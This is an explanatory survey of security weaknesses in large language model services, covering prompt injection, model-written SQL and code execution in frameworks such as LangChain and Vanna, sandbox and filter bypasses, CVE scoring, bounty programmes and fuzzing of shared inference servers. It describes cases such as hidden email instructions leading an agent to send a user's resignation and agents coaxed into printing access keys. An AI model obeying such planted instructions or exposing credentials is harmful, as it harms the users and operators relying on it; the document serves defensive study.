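# Security vulnerabilities of large language model back-ends: manipulated inputs, account theft and the limits of bug bounty programmes

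## How a language model service is built and where attackers reach it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude surround that program with ordinary software and hardware: a login system, application code, databases and the servers that do the computing. Everything behind the chat window is the back end. Attackers target it for the same reasons they target any other company's servers, and also because it runs on expensive hardware and contains a model that acts on written requests. Companies defend it partly through bug bounty programmes, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. How much those payments can achieve depends on how attackers get in, which in turn depends on how the parts of the service fit together.

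### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk at a travel agency asks the agency's chat assistant to find a customer's complaint and draft a reply. The browser sends the request with a session token, a piece of data that the login system issued after checking the clerk's password. The back end accepts this token as proof of identity and, unless the service ties tokens to particular devices, cannot distinguish the clerk from anyone else who has a copy. The login system also stores the password records and the list of open sessions.

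Application code then assembles the prompt. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against AI agents, writes the result as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and the output of tools. The model should follow s and u but not any instructions in d. In the travel agency, d includes the complaint, which a stranger wrote. The application code holds the database passwords, and the agency trusts it to fetch only what this clerk may read. It often fetches more because the document permissions are wrong. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on the systems that the chip maker NVIDIA had tested, Harang (2024) observed that people are terrible at maintaining these permissions and that search tools built on language models are very good at finding documents left open.

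Many firms place a gateway between their applications and the companies that supply models. It forwards requests, switches to another supplier when one fails, tracks spending and holds the suppliers' API keys, the secret strings with which a program uses a paid service in its owner's name. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) points out that the encryption protecting a request from the application usually ends at the gateway, so the gateway's operator can see prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, encrypts suppliers' keys in its database but leaves logged requests, logged responses and cached prompts in plain text, according to its documentation. The administrator uses a master key to create all the gateway's other keys, according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* page. If the operator sets no separate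 encryption key, LiteLLM derives one from the master key, so a single string protects both the administration of the gateway and the suppliers' keys stored in it.

The request now reaches the inference server, the program that loads the model and computes its answers. This server may be in the supplier's data centre or, if the agency runs an open model, on the agency's own premises. It needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) in usable form, the prompts it is working on, and a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server need not process the same text again. Inference servers tend to rely on their network being secure. The developers' *Security* guide for vLLM, one of the most popular inference servers, warns that traffic between the machines of a larger installation is insecure by default and that the API key protects only some of the server's addresses.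 Operators should put the server behind a firewall and a reverse proxy, a front server that lets through only approved kinds of request.

Sometimes the model's output is a request to use a tool, for example to search the complaints, send an email or run code. The service then carries out the request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes three parts of that service. These are a session log, a "harness" that calls the model and passes on its tool requests, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where the model's code runs. Anthropic first put all three in one container, together with access tokens. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. The company later moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault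 that the sandbox cannot reach. A proxy now fetches the right credential and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles the credential.

The draft reply travels back through the same programs, which write it to the conversation database and usually to several logs. Harang warned that logs copy long excerpts of confidential documents into places with different access rules, and that a link in the finished answer can carry data to an outsider's server if the reader clicks on it.

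### Crafted input, open servers and stolen logins

Attackers reach this chain in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Crafted input arrives as a message or file of the kind the service is meant to accept. Some of it is text that manipulates the model. For example, a hotel sends the travel agency an invoice containing white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to forward the customer list. Other input is data that breaks ordinary software, as when a visitor uploads a tiny file that specifies an enormous image and the server runs out of memory trying to unpack it. Developers can correct the software error, but manipulation is harder to deal with because of how the model itself works.

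An attacker needs no trickery to use a server whose configuration leaves it open to anyone. For example, a university group might start an inference server for a weekend demonstration, forget to restrict who can connect, and return on Monday to find strangers running jobs on it. This is called a misconfiguration, and it can happen even when the code contains no error. It is common enough that Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted 320,102 publicly reachable services in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*.

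The remaining route is for an attacker to use someone else's valid login or key. For example, a programmer's home computer might be infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens. A week later, someone who bought a stolen token could open the company's chatbot account without typing a password. Every program in the chain would be working as designed. The remedy is to cancel the stolen credential, but someone must first notice the theft.

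Real attacks combine these routes. An attacker may plant text in a web page to obtain a key, or use a key they already hold to look for an open server.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the operator or user. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads for someone else. The indirect kind matters more to the security of a back end, because the attacker needs no account and the victim does nothing unusual. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI had trained a model to find weaknesses in its own browser agent, and this model wrote an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's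 resignation to the chief executive. That was an internal test, but criminals are trying the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email protection and so has an interest in the finding, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, whereas a security flaw lets someone cross a boundary that protects other people's data, money or machines. Harang's slides labelled jailbreaking "still not a security issue", which is fair for a plain chatbot, since extracting forbidden content from it doesn't give the user access to anyone else's data or systems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026)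 notes that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. Whether a prompt causes a security problem therefore depends on the permissions around the model, and bounty programmes draw their rules along much the same line.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless program passes it to the database as if the program's own developer had written it. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language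 models have no equivalent fix because they have no separate channel for commands. The system prompt, the question and the complaint letter all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next one.

Developers tag text as the user's, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each its proper authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how those tags affect the model internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tag varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Style overrode the tags: passages written in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability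 of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. The classifier's results also tracked the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

Models can be trained to recognise familiar attacks, so tests that replay those attacks can understate the risk. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web-browsing tasks and found that fixed injections succeeded at most 4% of the time. When the attacking program could revise its text in up to 64 attempts, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. An outsider who cannot see the target's responses would succeed less often. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt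 Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defending models resisted less as the attacking model grew more capable.

OpenAI considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real powers that a stranger can mislead, and restricting those powers with ordinary code. For example, while the model is reading a stranger's email, the code should let it do only what the stranger could do.

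### What control of the back end gives an attacker

An attacker who controls the back end harms everyone who uses the service, and may keep that control for months, whereas a bad answer harms only the people who rely on it. Logs and caches hold other people's conversations, often unencrypted. A thief with the gateway's keys can run up bills with several suppliers at once. The inference server holds the weights, which for a private model may be the most valuable thing its owner has, and an attacker who controls the server can use its graphics processors for their own purposes. According to vLLM's guide, anyone who can reach an unprotected server can run the model without credentials, stop it for everyone else and, in some set-ups, change its weights.

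If an attacker changes the model's weights or a gateway is malicious, every customer receives the answers the attacker chooses. Wang and Tian cite a study of 428 commodity routers, a kind of gateway, which found some inserting malicious code into the tool calls they returned. One drained funds from a wallet that the researchers had set up as bait.

### How a flaw gets a number, a score and a reward

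People repairing a flaw in widely used software need a common name for it. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe a voluntary international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier and a record. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers. A maker that is not authorised can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the office of last resort. If the maker refuses or does not reply, the finder can apply instead. Applicants are asked for the type of problem, the product, the version, a description and references. As a rule of thumb, according to the practical guide *The CVE Program Explained*, a flaw probably qualifies if it could affect another user of the same software. One firm's open server or stolen password therefore normally gets no identifier, so the catalogue is a poor guide to these two of the three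 ways attackers get in.

Severity has its own scale, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, gives 7.5 to a weakness in the way vLLM's machines communicate. Version 3.1 of the scale adds a figure for ease of attack to a figure for damage. This flaw is reachable over a network, simple to use, and requires neither an account nor any action by a user, which gives

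8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, damage is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high and 0 if absent. The entry records a high loss of availability and nothing else, so damage comes to about 3.60. The sum, 7.48, rounds up to 7.5. Oddly, the entry's title is "Data exposure". Had its assessors also entered a high loss of confidentiality, the score would have been 9.1. So a score depends on judgement, and it contains no information about how many servers run the faulty version or whether anyone has attacked them.

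The finder of a flaw usually starts by reading the bounty programme's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports on. The finder tests within those limits and sends in a description of the flaw with steps to reproduce it. Staff of the company, or of a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs the programme for it, then triage the report. They repeat the steps and set aside reports that are false, trivial, out of scope or already known. If the flaw is real, the company rates its severity and bases the payment on that rating. Some companies pay once they confirm the flaw, others only after they fix it. Engineers write the fix, the finder may check it, and the flaw is then published, with a CVE number where one applies. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out the same reporting process, whether or not it offers payment.

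### Kinds of evidence

No single method observes all of this, and many of the numbers come from firms that sell protection against the danger they are counting.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code studies | A program contains a dangerous path | An attacker may have no way to reach that path |
| Laboratory tests | An attack works under stated conditions | Live services may differ from the test set-up |
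| Vulnerability reports | A product had a particular flaw | They cover only what people looked for and disclosed |
| Internet scans | A server answered from outside on a given date | An answer proves neither valuable data nor harm |
| Decoy servers | What intruders do once they find a target | Bait attracts mainly automated, unselective attackers |
| Incident reports | How a real break-in unfolded | The victim or a vendor chooses what to publish |
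| Counts of stolen logins | Credentials are in criminal hands | Many may be duplicates or no longer work |
| Investigations of stolen keys | How thieves use and resell access | Cases are few and seldom typical |
| Bounty rules and policy studies | What companies promise to accept and pay | Promises do not show what companies repair |
| Programme records | How many reports led to payment or a fix | Flaws that nobody reported leave no trace |

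## Code studies of applications that run what the model writes

Many applications let people ask questions of a company database in plain language. A model turns the question into a query or a short program, and the server runs it. Anyone who can influence what the model writes can therefore influence what the server does. Since 2023, researchers have searched for this weakness by reading source code and then attacking the software built on that code.

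### How a question becomes a command

Suppose the travel agency adds a page where customers can ask about hotels and their own bookings, and one customer asks for the five best-reviewed hotels in Lisbon. The developers would probably build the page with a framework, a library of ready-made parts for applications that use language models. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) traced how one popular framework, LangChain, handles such a question. LangChain copies the question into a template with the names of the database's tables and columns, and prompts the model to write a matching query in SQL, the language used to query databases. It stops the model after the query, because the model would otherwise make up the results. LangChain then extracts the query, sends it to the database, and prompts the model to turn the real results into an answer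 in ordinary words. Some applications also offer a chart, for which the server prompts the model to write a short Python program and then runs it.

An attacker's wording takes effect when the server sends the model's query to the database, which runs it with the permissions of the application's account, whoever typed the question. If that account can read the whole customer table, a customer who gets the model to request the whole table will receive it. Parameterised queries do not prevent this, because the model writes the command itself from the customer's words. Running the charting program is more dangerous still, because Python can open files, start other programs and contact other computers.

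Pedro and colleagues built a small job-advertising site with a chatbot of this kind and gave its database account full rights. With LangChain's standard template, they deleted a table, changed a record and copied out users' details, each in 30 out of 30 attempts. They then added instructions to the template forbidding changes to the data and queries about other users. These stopped the crudest requests, but reworded attacks got past them every time.

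An attacker could act without using the chat, by planting text in a job advertisement. The text entered the prompt when somebody else asked about vacancies and made the chatbot replace a user's email address with the attacker's, a step towards taking over that user's account. The researchers also tried their attacks on six other models of the time. GPT-4 resisted best and the email attack failed on it, but the other attacks still worked with more elaborate wording. Those success rates are weak evidence about today's models. The lasting problem is the design, which relied on the model alone to protect the database from a stranger's question.

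JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes a flaw in the charting step of Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns questions into SQL and, by default, charts the results. JFrog's researchers first tried to get the model to ignore its instructions, but its reply was not valid SQL and the database rejected it. They then got the model to write a valid query that contained their instruction as a harmless piece of text. Vanna copied the query into its next prompt, which asked for charting code. The model followed the instruction and put the researchers' commands into that code, which the server ran.

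Tong Liu, a security researcher in Beijing, independently found the same flaw and reported it through Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. The flaw received two CVE numbers, so a count of CVE numbers includes it twice. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening installations, which leaves each developer who uses the library to secure their own. JFrog's article advertises a code scanner that the company sells, but Liu's discovery supports the finding.

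### Tracing the path through source code

A flaw like Vanna's leaves a trace in the program text: a chain of functions that leads from the one accepting a user's question to one that runs text as a program. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a tool called LLMSmith that finds such chains in Python frameworks. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's server over a network.)

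LLMSmith works backwards from a dangerous function, such as the one in Python that runs whatever text it receives. It finds the files that mention this function, maps which functions call which in those files alone, and picks out the caller. It then searches for that caller's own caller, and so on, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. Because it maps only a few files at a time, it analysed 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, an older tool that maps everything, had produced nothing for LangChain after 24 hours.

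LLMSmith does not follow data along the chain, so Liu and colleagues checked by hand whether a user's words could reach the end. Of the 51 chains it found, 44 could run arbitrary code. The team found 20 flaws across the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone. Developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and the team obtained 13 CVE numbers, six with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Auto-GPT was the only framework without a flaw on the list. LLMSmith had found two chains in it, but Auto-GPT ran the model's code in an isolated environment.

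A flawed framework does harm only if a working service uses it, so the researchers collected 51 live applications. Of these, 24 had public source code that called one of six flawed functions. The other 27 came mostly from app directories, which the team searched for descriptions similar to those of the first 24.

The researchers tested each application in stages. After checking that it worked, they asked for calculations that a model cannot get right without running a program, because a model may invent plausible output when the server has executed nothing. Next they asked for a harmless system command. If that failed, they tried again with wording meant to get past the model's refusal or the server's code filter. In the last stages, they tested whether the server could contact outside computers and whether an attacker could take lasting control of it.

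The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Seven of the 16 needed no special wording. An attacker could take full control of 14 servers and also gain administrator rights on four of them.

The team chose applications that were likely to be weak, so the one-in-three figure does not apply to AI applications in general. It may also understate the danger to applications that run model-written code. Of the 34 that withstood attack, 13 malfunctioned, 10 could not run code, and only two had an identifiable protection against the attack. The researchers broke into 14 of the 24 applications with public source code but only three of the other 27. Having the source code makes an attack easier, and nine of the 27 could not run programs.

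Most of these applications kept their OpenAI API key where any program on the server could read it, so an intruder could steal it. On a local copy of one application, the researchers also changed the code to record the keys that later users typed in. Eight of the 11 framework teams answered the researchers' reports within a day or two, but their fixes often took a long time. Seven reports to application developers went unanswered. The researchers earned $1,350 in bounties for the whole project.

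### A small share of known flaws, and fixes that failed

LLMSmith searched for only one type of flaw, so its results don't show how common that flaw is compared with others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) covered all types in *SoK*. They gathered more than 4,000 reports from public catalogues, Huntr and security firms, discarded duplicates and irrelevant entries, and classified by hand 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, dating from January 2023 to October 2024. Mishandled model output accounted for 28 of the vulnerabilities (5.3%), and for 21.1% of the 133 injection flaws, in which software passes on untrusted text without making it safe. A much older type of flaw, which lets an attacker use a doctored file path to reach files outside the permitted folder, was far more common, with 130 cases.

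These are shares of reported flaws, so they depend on what people looked for. Huntr supplied 397 of the 597 reports the team examined by hand, so the sample leans towards the interests of bounty hunters on one platform. The 5.3% may also be too low, because a flaw that runs model-written code also fits ordinary code injection, a separate category with 29 entries.

Fixes existed for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities (56.7%). Of those fixes, 24 did not work, resulting in 34 further vulnerabilities. The 8% failure rate is probably a minimum, since a bad fix tends to be discovered only when somebody gets around it. One failed fix was for LlamaIndex, a framework in which LLMSmith had found that a prompt could run code on the server. The developers' fix rejected programs that contained certain patterns, but a later attack avoided those patterns and still ran code.

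### Which defences hold

*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the experience of NVIDIA's red team, whose staff attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. In the team's experience, developers most often try to protect an application by instructing the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes adding a second model to judge requests or replies. Testers routinely got past both. They posed as administrators, led the model on gradually, or asked for an ordinary task with a hidden effect, such as installing a software package that runs an attacker's code during installation. Newer models made this harder, but with enough time and skill the team could still subvert nearly all of them. Pedro and colleagues had also tried a second model, which inspected query results for planted instructions. It caught the planted text in their tests, but they rated it only a partial defence because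 an attacker can aim a prompt injection at the inspecting model too.

A restricted interpreter runs the model's program but blocks functions or keywords on a forbidden list, or anything missing from a permitted one. PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables of data, had such a filter. Liu and colleagues bypassed it by combining a trick that made the model write a forbidden program with another that got the program past the filter.

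NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the PandasAI flaw was handled. An outsider had reported the problem publicly in April 2023. NVIDIA's red team reported further weaknesses in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. In November the red team showed that there were still other ways around the filter, and the flaw received its CVE number only in February 2025. The red team had got past the filter by using libraries that the permitted libraries had loaded. Python offers many ways to perform the same operation, and whoever writes the filter has to anticipate all of them. The maintainers eventually added an extension that runs the code in a container, a sandbox with its own files and processes.

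Auto-GPT already ran the model's code in a container, which is why LLMSmith's two chains led to no flaw there. This protection depends on the container's settings. Other researchers had earlier found that code inside Auto-GPT's container could escape by overwriting the container's configuration file. Starting a fresh container for every program also takes time. Two of the live applications in Liu's sample instead ran the code in the user's browser, so an attacker who typed a malicious request would attack only their own machine. This made the first start slow and reduced the choice of software libraries.

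For databases, the equivalent of a container is an account with few rights. Pedro and colleagues tested this and three other defences on a bookshop application with two million reviews. They gave its chatbot a separate read-only account, while the rest of the application kept its full access.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Deleting a table; changing a record; getting past a written ban on changes; changing an email address through planted text | Negligible |
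| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own records | Copying out a table; reading another user's data | About 2 milliseconds |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Copying out a table; reading another user's data | Under 1 millisecond |
| Second model inspecting query results | False answers and changed email addresses, both through planted text | About 0.4 seconds |

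Containers and restricted accounts protect better than filters because they do not have to detect attacks. The operating system or database checks each attempted action against a fixed rule, regardless of how the request was worded. If the chatbot's account has no right to delete, the database will reject a delete command even if the model writes one.

Permissions and containers block only some attacks. In the bookshop test, permissions applied to whole tables, so a customer could still read other people's rows in any table the chatbot could use. Rewriting the queries closed that gap. Permissions did not stop the false answers, because producing them required only read access. A container protects the server it runs on, but not the secrets stored inside it. Attacks by NVIDIA's testers were slower and less reliable against agents that could not contact outside computers, but the testers still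 got some of these agents to print access keys in the chat. The red team therefore recommends keeping long-lived keys away from the agent and blocking outgoing connections by default. NVIDIA makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it suggests, but the academic tests support similar conclusions.

### Whether the problem persists

Developers still build applications with the same fault more than three years after researchers began publishing these findings. In October 2025 NVIDIA's red team listed running model-written code first among the common weaknesses it had found in dozens of applications. Developers had often started by running such code to draw charts, then extended its use to calculations and database queries. The team recommended having the model choose from a short list of permitted functions and running free-form code only in an isolated environment. Its later *Four Ways* article,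 which covers six months of tests on agents, again includes this weakness among four recurring failures: tools that could run arbitrary code, missing access control, unrestricted outgoing connections and readable secrets.

Large software makers have the problem too. Microsoft (2026) found that a single prompt could exploit its own framework, Semantic Kernel, to start a program on the machine running the agent. The agent read a request, chose a tool and passed it settings, as its developers had intended. The attack needed no malicious attachment or memory-handling error. Microsoft has since addressed the flaw.

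Better models lower the odds of a successful attack without removing the underlying fault. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing vulnerability, such as a database connection with excessive rights or a page that displays unchecked text, and seldom creates a new one. They built a test application whose model could make web requests and tried to use it for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. Across five scenarios and seven models, success varied widely between models, although the application stayed the same. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore expose a vulnerability that it thought it had fixed.

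### What code analysis misses

A code search that starts from a list of dangerous functions finds only vulnerabilities that involve those functions. NVIDIA's testers showed that an agent can run code without having a tool for running code. If the agent can write files, an attacker can have it alter a settings file that another program later executes. A scan of the agent's own source for functions that run programs would miss this attack.

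Other paths are interrupted partway because frameworks often connect their parts only while the program is running, so the source contains no direct call from one function to the next. Eight of LLMSmith's chains involved such hidden calls, and the tool handled six. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists other places where connections are hidden, including plugins and tools on remote servers. LLMSmith also analyses only Python, while JavaScript and TypeScript projects accounted for 23.2% of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues collected.

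The start of a path is also hard to identify. In an ordinary web application, untrusted data comes in through known places such as forms. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that in an agent it can come from a retrieved document, the output of a tool or the settings the model generated for its last action. Wang and colleagues also count downloaded models as a source, since some model files can run code when a program opens them.

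Source code also does not show whether a model will follow a malicious prompt. PandasAI wrapped each question in a template so long that the model was less likely to follow a short malicious request. This protection was unintended, and Liu and colleagues learned how to overcome it only by trying different wordings on the running software. AgentFuzz, a later tool, automates the search for prompts that trigger a flaw.

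The damage a flaw can do also depends on how each company installs the software. The same flaw may let an attacker take over the server at one company and do almost nothing at another. An auditor cannot tell from a framework's code what rights an operator has given the database account, or whether the container can reach the internet.

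## Laboratory tests of servers that many users share

Some faults appear only when several people use a server at the same time, and reading the source code rarely reveals them. Researchers look for them by running their own inference servers and playing both the attacker and the other customers. The attacker in these tests is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests, so the tests do not cover the malformed data that causes many other flaws in the same programs.

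### Why customers share memory and computing time

A graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Reading them for one customer takes nearly as long as reading them for thirty, so inference servers collect requests into a batch and compute the next token for all of them together. The KV cache limits the size of the batch. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, estimate that the cache takes up roughly one megabyte per token, so a few dozen conversations can use more memory than the model.

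Servers store the results of processing repeated text only once. A token's cache entry depends on every token before it, so two requests can share entries only up to the first token that differs. For example, two customers of a travel agency's assistant may ask different questions, but both prompts begin with the same page of standing instructions. The server processes that page for the first customer and reuses the result for the second, who gets an answer sooner.

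Servers that many customers share should keep each person's data hidden from the others, which ChatGPT failed to do in 2023. Isolation also requires that one customer's requests do not change another's answers, that response times do not reveal other people's prompts, and that nobody's valid requests can delay or crash everyone else's.

### A fuzzer for overlapping requests

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a fuzzer built to test for such failures. A fuzzer is a program that tries many varied inputs to provoke faults. Most fuzzers vary one file or message at a time, but GRIEF varies a timed list of events. For example, one customer sends a long prompt, another sends a short one five milliseconds later, and the first disconnects before the answer arrives. GRIEF runs the list on a live server, then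 shifts the times, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two lists. It keeps the lists that cause odd behaviour or put the server under pressure, and varies them further.

GRIEF generates its own prompts, each with a standard beginning and a distinctive ending, so it is clear which requests should share cache entries. It can also repeat a prompt word for word alongside different requests, which rules out the prompt as the cause of any change in the answer.

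A changed answer does not prove a fault, however. The processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different size, and the tiny rounding differences can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. After that the rest of the answer may diverge too. GRIEF therefore repeats the request under controlled conditions, with the model always choosing its likeliest token, and finds the first position where the original answer and the replay differ. It then calculates

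Δ = L(replay token) − L(original token),

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token during the replay. GRIEF dismisses the difference as normal variation if the original token is among the replay's N likeliest tokens and Δ is below a tolerance ε. Otherwise it reports a fault.

Suppose N is 5 and ε is 0.5. The original answer recommended a "quiet" hotel and the replay a "calm" one. During the replay, the model gave "calm" a probability of 0.41 and "quiet" 0.39, so Δ = ln 0.41 − ln 0.39 ≈ 0.05. This is below ε, so GRIEF dismisses the case. In another case, the original answer put the hotel in Porto and the replay put it in Lisbon, with replay probabilities of 0.96 for Lisbon and 0.001 for Porto. GRIEF reports a fault because Δ ≈ 6.87, a difference that rounding is very unlikely to explain.

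The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference server, for eight hours each with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed ten and two had CVE numbers. Their summary table lists only 13: seven cases of corrupted data, four slowdowns and two crashes. The appendix does not explain the difference, but the table includes all ten confirmed cases, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed. A later University of Maryland article, *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), gave the totals as 16 found, ten confirmed and four with CVE numbers.

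### Answers that changed in company

Zhao and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model school mathematics problems to find out how corrupted data affects a customer. Each problem ran ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the suspected fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the triggering request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 all ten times. On another problem it found the right answer but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. On a third it gave a wrong answer first and then worked out the right one. The server reported no error. The paper does not give the share of problems affected.

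It is doubtful that one customer's data reached another. The wrong value of 63, which the paper's overview of representative failures describes as "copied from another request", is simply 48 plus 15. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed the same, and they concluded that the fault did not behave like a direct leak of text. The paper's experiments do not support the report in Brachfeld's article that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Nor do they support the statement that other people's conversations can appear word for word, which comes from the reporter's submission to a vulnerability database, VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*.

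In June 2026 the US government's catalogue entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141*, still recommended a patch. By late August, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) listed the flaw as disputed and noted that the patch had not worked. It quoted a third party who attributed the changed answers to harmless rounding in batches of different shapes. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed it as disputed at the end of October.

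Rounding would explain why the trigger's wording made no difference, provided that the batches had the same shape each time. The answers stayed stable when batched with a normal request, which is evidence against rounding, but the paper does not state whether that request gave the batch the same shape as the trigger did. It also does not report Δ for the wrong answers. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's setting that makes results independent of the batch would help to determine whether rounding was the cause.

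vLLM has had a leak between customers from another cause. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), a number in the program could grow too large for the space reserved for it. The server could then read the wrong customer's data within a batch and return part or all of that person's result. Version 0.27.0 fixed the error.

### Slowdowns and crashes from valid requests

The evidence for GRIEF's slowdown is much stronger. Eight simulated customers used a vLLM server while a ninth repeatedly sent the same kind of valid request, one at a time.

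| Phase | Other customers' requests that received a first token | Median wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 milliseconds |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 seconds |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 milliseconds |

Zhao and colleagues report that waiting time increased 1,361-fold, although their published medians give about 1,550-fold. Both figures cover only the 16 requests that received any response. After those, the other customers received nothing until the attack stopped.

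The attacker's request delayed other users' requests by creating extra work for the CPU, not simply by being ahead of them in a queue. The CPU runs the loop that directs the GPU for every user. The operating system kept suspending that loop, which left the GPU idle at times. Reordering requests would not help, since the same loop sets their order.

A CVE entry for vLLM probably describes this fault, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) credits the same reporter as the disputed entry and names a version the researchers tested. NVD's *CVE-2026-9540* still listed the fix as awaiting acceptance in August 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* advises operators to restrict network access, which blocks outsiders but would not prevent an attack by a paying customer.

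GRIEF found the crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The server was using adapters, small sets of extra weights that let one model serve several specialised purposes. A list of 53 valid events made the scheduler's record of active adapters differ from the set loaded, and an internal check then shut the program down. The server answered other requests normally between the cause and the crash, so its logs contained little to help an operator diagnose the failure. Developers could reproduce it from the list of events that GRIEF had saved.

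OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), which matches this crash, rates it 2.9 out of 10 and describes an attack as difficult, but the researchers' replay stopped a fresh server in about ten seconds. The fix was still waiting to be accepted in July. Like SGLang, vLLM has had this problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* covers a fault in vLLM before version 0.24.0 that valid simultaneous requests could trigger.

### Guessing other people's prompts

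A shared cache can leak text even when it works as designed. If the first token of an answer arrives unusually fast, the server has probably processed the same opening words recently. A customer can therefore send a guess and learn whether someone else has sent the same text.

vLLM's developers treated this as a flaw in versions before 0.9.0, and OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives it a score of only 2.6. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces the measurements from the advisory. When a guess matched one token of cached text, it was faster than a wrong guess about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. With eight matching tokens the figure was 99%.

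An attacker who can confirm each token of a prompt before moving on to the next needs at most 320,000 guesses to recover ten tokens if the model has a vocabulary of 32,000. They need far fewer if they use another model to predict likely continuations. Guessing all ten tokens at once would be hopeless, because there are 32,000¹⁰ possible combinations.

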